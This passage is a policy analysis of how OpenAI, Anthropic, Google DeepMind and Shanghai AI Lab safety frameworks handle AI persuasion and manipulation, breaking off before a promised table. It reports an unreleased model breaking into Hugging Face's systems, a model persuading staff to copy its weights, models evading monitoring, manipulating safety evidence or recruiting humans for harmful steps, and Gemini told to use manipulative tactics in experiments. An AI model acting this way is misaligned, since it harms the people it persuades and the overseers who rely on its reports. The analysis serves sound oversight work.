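Persuasion does worst on the last criterion. Political influence mostly builds up slowly and then fades, so opponents, journalists and regulators have time to respond. But some effects are hard to undo. Nobody reruns an election because voters change their minds a year later, and fraud victims may never recover their money. In 2023, OpenAI imagined testing whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location, which would also be hard to undo.

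A tracked risk must meet all five criteria, so leaving out persuasion is a fair reading of OpenAI's rules. But the company read them more generously for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in that category when its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This injures nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks it because faster AI progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. One could make a similar indirect case for tracking a model's ability to talk people out of their precautions.

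OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological threats is even harder to reconcile with its removal of persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking these threats largely because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but it made them a Research Category and promised more work. Persuasion also needs better tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it should not be a Research Category too.

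### The argument over the removal

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He agrees that society has to deal with many persuasion risks, and that other teams at OpenAI can handle those at the old Medium level. But he wouldn't leave risks at the High level to others, and he thinks society couldn't cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

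Mowshowitz also argues that a preparedness framework exists to track a risk long before it becomes a problem, so OpenAI shouldn't stop testing for persuasion just because today's models are not catastrophically persuasive. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, about the company's position. Its response called the position logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category. That recommendation seems right, although an AI's opinion isn't evidence for it.

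Other reactions were mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the revision for its clearer risk categories, while critics including the AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna drew attention to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update overall. His complaint was that OpenAI would no longer require safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose.

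The case for removing persuasion is that testing before release can't show how much harm it will do. A model with expert knowledge of weapons is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has access to it, and a laboratory can test for that knowledge. But the harm from an influence operation depends on who runs it, how many people it reaches and whether anyone counters it. After release, OpenAI can at least see which accounts generate political messages in bulk and close them.

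Karnofsky's warning about risks that build up over many small incidents supports the same conclusion. A company that delayed a model because its persuasive effect had grown by three points on an opinion scale would also give up something valuable for an unclear benefit, since the same ability helps a model explain vaccines or correct a conspiracy theory.

These are good reasons not to make release depend on persuasion, but weaker reasons to stop rating it. Publishing a rating is far less disruptive than delaying a release, and investigators who look for misuse would presumably like to know whether a new model is twice as persuasive as the last. Monitoring can also detect a coordinated campaign, which leaves a pattern across accounts, more easily than a popular chatbot that slightly shifts each user's views.

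### Manipulation returns without tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. This category is narrower in practice than the old persuasion category, which covered any content that convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them.

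The new document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its systemic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Systemic risk | Tiers | What the top tier describes |
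| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | 3 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| CBRN | 3 | Enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | 3 | Outperforming the best experts on most complex projects and evading monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | None | – |

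OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because this is a new area of systemic risk. The company is still early in working out how to assess that risk, and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The subject is new, but that does not fully explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it wrote three of them, with examples. It had written four levels for persuasion in 2023 and rated several models against them. Reusing those levels would have achieved little, since nobody knew how to test for a country-wide change agent, but OpenAI could have set a threshold at outperforming professional canvassers or expert debaters. Researchers were testing models against both by then.

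The gap matters when OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It reviews the tiers for each systemic risk and adds a safety margin, but manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI can still use judgment and monitoring, but monitoring begins only after release, so people would be exposed to a harmfully persuasive model until somebody noticed. This may be tolerable for a harm that builds slowly, but it would be a poor way to discover a model that could persuade almost anyone.

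### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, when manipulation still had no threshold, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, the highest cybersecurity level, for Astra, a model still in development.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It had also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user's account full control. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component, it also found and used two more that nobody had reported.

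The second version of the framework made the Critical threshold somewhat easier to reach. The first version, from 2023, required a model to develop working attacks "across all software projects", while the second requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Astra's results are alarming under either version.

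The framework led OpenAI to stop Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements, limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and train it to resist misuse. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The seven main points of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release do not mention persuasion.

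The process also revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI handled a danger it was tracking. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

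OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the Preparedness Framework would change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update.

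OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes the company as still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. According to the August announcement, the revision will bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The announcement does not mention persuasion, so the category seems unlikely to return, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out.

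Astra is strong evidence that OpenAI was right to concentrate on technical dangers. Persuasion was the first category to reach Medium, but it never went higher while OpenAI rated it. Cybersecurity was the only category where o3-mini was still rated Low in January 2025, yet 19 months later cybersecurity became the first category to reach Critical. The order in which models became about as good as ordinary people in each category did not predict where they would first become dangerous enough for the top tier. A company that had put most of its effort into persuasion because it reached Medium first would have been less ready for Astra.

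But OpenAI could follow that rise because it had kept testing for hacking when the rating was Low. It stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, six months before the start of the experiments in which models beat champion debaters, so it has no comparable ratings to show how far that ability has risen since.

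## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from one ladder to separate thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The first version gave every model a single overall level. The current version has four separate thresholds, none of which concerns persuading the public. Anthropic assesses manipulation under a different document, which it wrote to comply with new laws.

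### One level for each model

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What put a model there |
| --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons instructions that are too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's |
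| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or a limited ability to act alone |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined, because such models seemed too far off |

Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. Each level came with safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. It also promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests were due by the time it developed an ASL-3 model.

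Either weapons skills or autonomy could move a model up to ASL-3, so the policy did not depend on which came first, only on one of them arriving before any other ability that called for stronger safeguards. On the most natural reading, a model that was extremely persuasive but poor at weapons and at working alone would have stayed at ASL-2. The phrase "catastrophic misuse" could have covered mass propaganda, but Anthropic's own example was a biological weapon.

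The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that beat paid human persuaders came out in October 2024, about seven months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards were aimed at weapons development and theft of model weights, not persuasion.

### Levels become sets of safeguards

According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.0, from October 2024, changed "ASL" to refer to sets of safeguards instead of models. New capability thresholds determined which set a model needed.

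Version 2.0 also demoted autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. This ability automatically triggered stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but version 2.0 made it a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

Some of the other changes affect how quickly safeguards can start. Version 1.0 required a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature to support a specific number. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because teams had been sacrificing the quality of tests for frequency. In the uncovered-period formula,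 this change could increase m, the time before a test reveals that a model has crossed a threshold, by up to three months. Better tests might be worth the delay, though less so when models improve quickly.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) set two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for automating AI research. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 protection against theft but not against misuse. It also needed a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

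In this version, Anthropic also dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. Its reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is the main objection to a ladder. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

The old duty had at least required Anthropic to consider the next danger by a deadline. The new duty first applied within two months, when Anthropic moved some models to ASL-3. Version 2.2, published that May, changed only which insiders the security standard had to guard against. Anthropic did not add a threshold for persuasion, though it may have reviewed the thresholds and found nothing to add.

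### Arguments in place of lists

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic stopped prescribing controls for future models. It explained that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would then be enough. Under the policy, a developer should instead make a "strong argument" at each threshold that its models won't cause a catastrophe. For basic weapons help, that would probably mean showing that its filters are hard to defeat and its weights are hard to steal. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for protections it already has.

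These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet all of them on its own. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI points out that the new policy no longer implies a pause when risks are too high. Its researchers disliked the rewrite at first, but came to view it more favourably because Anthropic now has to publish regular Risk Reports and safety goals.

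An argument has to address whatever the model can do at the time, so it can handle abilities that emerge in any order, which a list of controls written two years earlier can't. But somebody has to judge the argument, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good one. Its policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, asks for it.

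### The four thresholds of version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Anthropic pairs each threshold with a plan for its own models.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's plan for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to get and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
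| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, given wide access and moderate skill at working alone and covertly | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk |
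| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and get outside review |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that this model had passed the first weapons threshold but not the second, though it was somewhat unsure about the second (*System Card*, 2026).

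Version 3.4 mentions manipulation only as something a model might do to its users or to the people checking its safety. A developer's argument for the misalignment threshold, for example, might include evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. A campaign that uses Claude to mislead voters does not fall under any of the four thresholds.

### Why persuasion is missing

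In a footnote to version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky and said it was consulting experts, but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Two weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

Version 3.4 does not include that footnote. It keeps only a general explanation that the policy covers catastrophic risk, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses other concerns through its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which forbids using Claude for misinformation and fraud, among other things.

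The 2025 reason was temporary, and the large persuasion experiments published since then have weakened it. The scope explanation holds up better, because better measurement alone does not make a harm catastrophic. The scope explanation doesn't strictly exclude persuasion, since manipulation at a large enough scale could destabilise global systems. But the measured effects of persuasion are modest and fade, so Anthropic can reasonably judge that such an outcome is less likely than a catastrophe involving weapons.

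A short list also has a practical advantage. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal safety risk. But a company that struggles to test a few abilities properly would probably do worse with a longer list.

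Anthropic may guard against an ability even if its policy sets no threshold for it. Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking, yet Fable 5.1 comes with filters that block risky cybersecurity work, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some harmless requests too. The company also treats hacking as a potential catastrophe in its proposal for regulation, which covers biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Manipulation is missing from both the proposal and the policy, so Anthropic seems to have settled on leaving it out.

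### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's frontier AI law took effect. Anthropic said in the announcement that the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation. The company may have added it later or left it out of the first summary.

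The most likely reason for including it is that the framework also serves the European Union's code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that code, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that a developer should always assess. It defines the risk as enabling someone to strategically distort what people do or believe by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. This definition covers the election campaign that the Responsible Scaling Policy misses.

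The compliance framework sorts abilities into tiers, and Anthropic's test results refer to a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has no tiers for this risk. So although both companies leave persuasion out of their main frameworks, Anthropic has done more to define what level of manipulation would count as serious.

Its main test measures whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform, where it has to deal with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to keep people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so the score reflects what the model could do rather than what the public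 version would agree to do.

This tests long-horizon competence as much as persuasion. A model could write superb messages and still fail by mismanaging the accounts. Running a whole campaign is closer to the harm that worries regulators than a nine-minute chat about tax policy, but a test like this would miss a chatbot that persuades people one at a time.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run an influence operation on its own. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test no longer appeared hard enough to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated rather than human.

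Both objections are sound. A simulated audience may be much easier to fool than a real one. Mythos 5.1 is also a stronger class of model than Opus 5, so the two results don't measure two months of progress.

Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, however, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a listed threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic did this for biology when its tests became ambiguous. If manipulation had been on the 2025 list, the September result would probably have triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, and the additional safeguards it named in the card's summary were for biology and cybersecurity.

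This is another case of the late-measurement problem, but it would be fairly cheap to fix. Researchers already test persuasion on thousands of paid participants, and Anthropic could fund a similar trial on harmless topics. The trial could not safely reproduce voter suppression, but it could show whether success with simulated people predicts success with real ones.

### When safety rests on what a model can't do

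An inability argument holds that a model is safe because every route to a given harm requires a certain ability and the model lacks it. If both premises are true, nobody needs to know what the model wants or whether it would behave well, which makes this the simplest kind of safety argument.

Anthropic has relied on such arguments from the start. Version 2.1 called for strong evidence that a model lacked the skills a threshold described. Under version 3.4, the case that a model won't commit serious sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

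These arguments stop working as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That month, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower research threshold was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 so it would not have to rely on that judgment alone.

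Skill at influencing people undermines the other premise, that every route requires the model to have the ability itself. Someone who can't repair a car can still get it repaired by persuading a mechanic. Similarly, a model that lacks a technical or physical skill might get help from a person who has it.

Suppose a harm depends on one technical step. Let a be the chance that the model can do the step alone, and q the chance that it persuades a capable person to do it if it can't. The chance that the step gets done is

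a + (1 − a)q.

With invented figures of 2 percent for a and zero for q, the answer is 2 percent. If q is 10 percent, it rises to 11.8 percent. A test of technical ability measures only a, so it gives the same result in both cases, however accurate it is.

The same arithmetic shows the value of requiring several people. If three people must agree to the step, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, q falls to 0.1 percent and the total to about 2.1 percent. People are not fully independent, since colleagues often trust the same evidence, but each additional person might also notice a problem and report it.

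Nobody knows a realistic value for q. The persuasion experiments measured opinions, petition signatures and small donations, and none of those is close to persuading a trained employee to do something seriously harmful. The problem matters less for weapons misuse, where a person already wants to cause harm and the main question is whether the model can teach them how. It matters most for the misalignment threshold, where the model would be seeking help.

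For that threshold, Anthropic uses more than technical tests. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, it expects its argument to draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about how models behave towards users. These measures limit what a persuaded person could do, or make the model less likely to attempt persuasion. But evidence about behaviour can be less stable than evidence of inability. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

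Version 3.4 still makes one assumption about the order in which capabilities emerge. Anthropic recognises that models might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, but it requires the most demanding standards of evidence only at the automated-research threshold, when models may be doing much of the safety analysis. Models were already beating expert persuaders in text conversations while Anthropic still rated its own models well below its researchers. People judge safety evidence long before AI automates research, so a developer that relies on an inability argument would benefit from testing persuasion from the beginning.

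## Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Lab: frameworks with a manipulation threshold

Google's main safety framework has a threshold for manipulation, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's main frameworks lack. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, also has one and has used it to rate other companies' models. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab judged most models persuasive enough to need stronger safeguards, while Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to its early-warning level. Much of the difference comes from where each set its threshold.

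### From testing persuasion to setting a threshold

Google DeepMind tested its models' persuasion abilities before it set a threshold for them. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested the Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous abilities. Two months later, version 1.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework set no threshold for persuasion.

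Google added a manipulation threshold 16 months later, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if extra harm "at severe scale" could reasonably result. The wording is the same in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

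To meet the definition, a model must change both what people believe and what they do, and it must do so in its own conversations. This seems to exclude a model that writes propaganda for someone else to post, and the definition covers little of the fake-account campaigns that Anthropic tests for. The harm must also go beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google lists manipulation under misuse, so the threshold concerns people who use a model to manipulate others, not a chatbot whose developer has accidentally made it too flattering. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially" or "severe".

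Google's framework gives manipulation its own threshold, so it doesn't rely on persuasion emerging before or after other capabilities. Its effectiveness depends on whether the threshold is low enough and whether Google would notice a model crossing it.

### What "exploratory" changes

Google marks the manipulation level "exploratory". Research on manipulation as a severe risk is young, and Google says it may change the level substantially.

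Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory but judges it by the same risk criteria as its weapons and hacking thresholds. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google must review a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before release. Version 3.0 of the framework also had exploratory thresholds for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals of its own, but gave no criteria for deciding whether that risk was acceptable. By version 3.1, the misalignment threshold had lost the exploratory label, and only manipulation still had it.

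Each threshold also has a recommended level of protection against theft of the model's weights. The levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

| Threshold | Security in version 3.0 | Security in version 3.1 | Google's main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons (CBRN) | 2 | 2+ | Defences are hard to build, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
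| Hacking | 2 | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation can help |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speeding up AI research | 3 | 3 | Thieves could move on to more powerful models |
| Automating AI research | 4 | 4 | Thieves could reach far greater abilities in a short time |

Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for example through background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google raised all three misuse thresholds to this level at the same time, so the change doesn't reflect new concern about manipulation.

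The best argument for OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework is also that the harm is slow and society can resist it. Google drew a milder conclusion from the same argument, keeping the threshold but declining to spend heavily on security.

### Three ways the threshold could fail to act

Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google set one for CBRN weapons and another for models that are good at evading oversight. It has set none for hacking or manipulation, though it may add more as it learns more about the risks.

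Manipulation is probably the domain that most needs a lower capability level. Experiments so far show modest effects that fade, and much larger effects on what people buy. If manipulation does serious damage, it will more likely do so through many medium-sized harms, such as people losing savings to a persuasive investment bot, than through one disaster. Google's framework would require nothing specific of a model that caused only medium-sized harms like these.

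Google also considers what other companies have released. If another public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, Google may decide that releasing its own adds little risk. This is reasonable in principle, since withholding one of several equally dangerous models protects few people, but if every developer reasoned this way, none would have to act. The exception could also apply to manipulation more often than to weapons, because models from many developers are able to persuade people.

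The last weakness is that Google may not repeat its tests when it updates a model. It runs the full set before a model's first release. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has changed enough to need them again, based on factors such as its size, origin and general benchmark scores. A post-training update like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive might not raise Gemini's general scores enough to prompt a new test. Google can also run quick automated tests, but its main manipulation test needs hundreds of human participants.

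### Ten thousand people and three subjects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind that test and a much larger trial of it. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Each participant dealt with one of three subjects. Some gave their view on a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Some divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. The rest chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

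Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked for at least five turns to Gemini, which had a goal they didn't know about. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

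Finally, participants stated their position again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake extra bonus money on their chosen investment, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser.

The table gives the share of people who did what the model or the cards were meant to persuade them to do, calculated from the study's counts. "Switched" covers only those who started on the other side.

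| Outcome | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

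Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of switching sides on a policy were about 0.96 to 1 with the manipulative Gemini and 0.46 to 1 with the cards, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio was 3.4 for switching funds and 1.4 for switching supplements. The differences in policy donations and in all the health actions could be due to chance.

Gemini was therefore most effective in finance and least effective in health. Among people who already leaned towards a supplement, 50 percent became surer of it after talking to the version of Gemini that had only the goal, compared with 58 percent after reading the cards.

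Some of the contrast arises because the health cards, which imitated reviews from other users, were unusually convincing and therefore harder for Gemini to outperform. Participants also found Gemini repetitive on health and rated its knowledge lower than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made Gemini follow its instructions rigidly. If they are right, safeguards that weren't designed to prevent manipulation still reduced it.

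The cards are a sensible comparison for Google's purposes, because the threshold concerns what a model adds to a world without generative AI. But that world also includes human salespeople and campaigners. The odds ratios show how much better a conversation works than reading one-sided material, which is easier to outperform than the canvassers and debaters in other experiments. They also can't be compared with results measured against a neutral chat.

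Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, while British and American participants were often alike. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to take the action the model promoted, even though it strengthened their existing beliefs less often, so a test that recorded only beliefs would have ranked the countries wrongly.

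### More manipulation, same result

The study also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, which is its propensity, separately from its efficacy, or how well it succeeded. The researchers chose eight tactics:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- turning people against an out-group
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
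- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

Another language model then read every reply in the policy conversations and marked the tactics it found.

Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. The researchers counted tactics only on the subject of policy, where the two versions still did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes.

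People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked an out-group or raised doubts about other sources. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The tactic counts are less reliable than the outcomes. The model that marked the tactics was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent on a set of mostly difficult ones. When experts reviewed some of the difficult replies, their agreement with the model scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed even less with ordinary human raters, so part of the problem is that people don't share a clear idea of what separates a strong argument from an appeal to fear.

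Simulated conversations also gave much higher rates. When another AI played the participant, tactics appeared in 64.5 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and 22.3 percent of replies from the version given only the goal. A developer that measured propensity only with simulated users might conclude that its model was more than twice as manipulative as it is with real people.

"Harmful manipulation" may not be a separate ability that a test can isolate, which is awkward for a framework with a manipulation threshold. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. But they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because it doesn't distinguish between fair and unfair ways of changing someone's mind. Google's test of its manipulation threshold therefore measures persuasion, and a model could reach the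 threshold without using any tactic on the list.

That may be the right way to test for severe harm. If a model talks someone into a ruinous investment, they lose the money whether it used fear or selective facts. But training a model to avoid manipulative tactics, however worthwhile, might then do little to lower its score.

The study did not test several of the more worrying cases: voice or video, highly personalised messages, vulnerable people, and chatbots that serve as companions or romantic partners. It also could not ethically cause real harm, so inferring harm "at severe scale" from a staked dollar still requires judgment.

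### Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold

Google uses an alert threshold, set slightly below a Critical Capability Level, to test whether a model is approaching that level. The threshold serves as the buffer in Karnofsky's if-then scheme, because it is meant to flag a model before the model can reach the full level between rounds of testing. A model that reaches the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan.

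Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results for the model, which was released that November. To test manipulation, Google compared 421 people who talked to a version of Gemini instructed to persuade them with 189 who read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were not close to the alert threshold.

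Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only task was to help the user decide. Google saw no sign that using these tactics more often made it more effective, which is consistent with the later, larger study. Google also had outside testers send about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and they rarely got openly harmful replies.

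The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the level is probably right, given how much harm the level requires, but the evidence was weaker than the result suggests. All the participants in the comparison were in Britain, and the only actions Google measured were petitions and donations, which belong to the policy experiments. The larger study, by Google researchers, found bigger effects on financial choices and different behaviour in India. It recommends testing each high-stakes subject and each region where people will use a model. Google decided to release Gemini 3 Pro before that recommendation was made, and the testing behind the decision didn't meet it.

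Google does not publish the value of its alert threshold for manipulation either, so outsiders can't tell how far below it Gemini 3 Pro was, or whether a model that out-argues champion debaters would reach it.

Hacking was much closer to its threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. Google concluded that it was still below the full level because it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework. Manipulation was not among the first domains to reach an alert threshold in Google's framework, although it was the one with the most evidence of human-level ability.

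### Shanghai's yellow line

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated 18 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It used a framework the lab had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can release them normally while monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and models in the red zone should not go ahead.

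No model crossed a red line. The table sets the lab's ratings beside Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro four months later.

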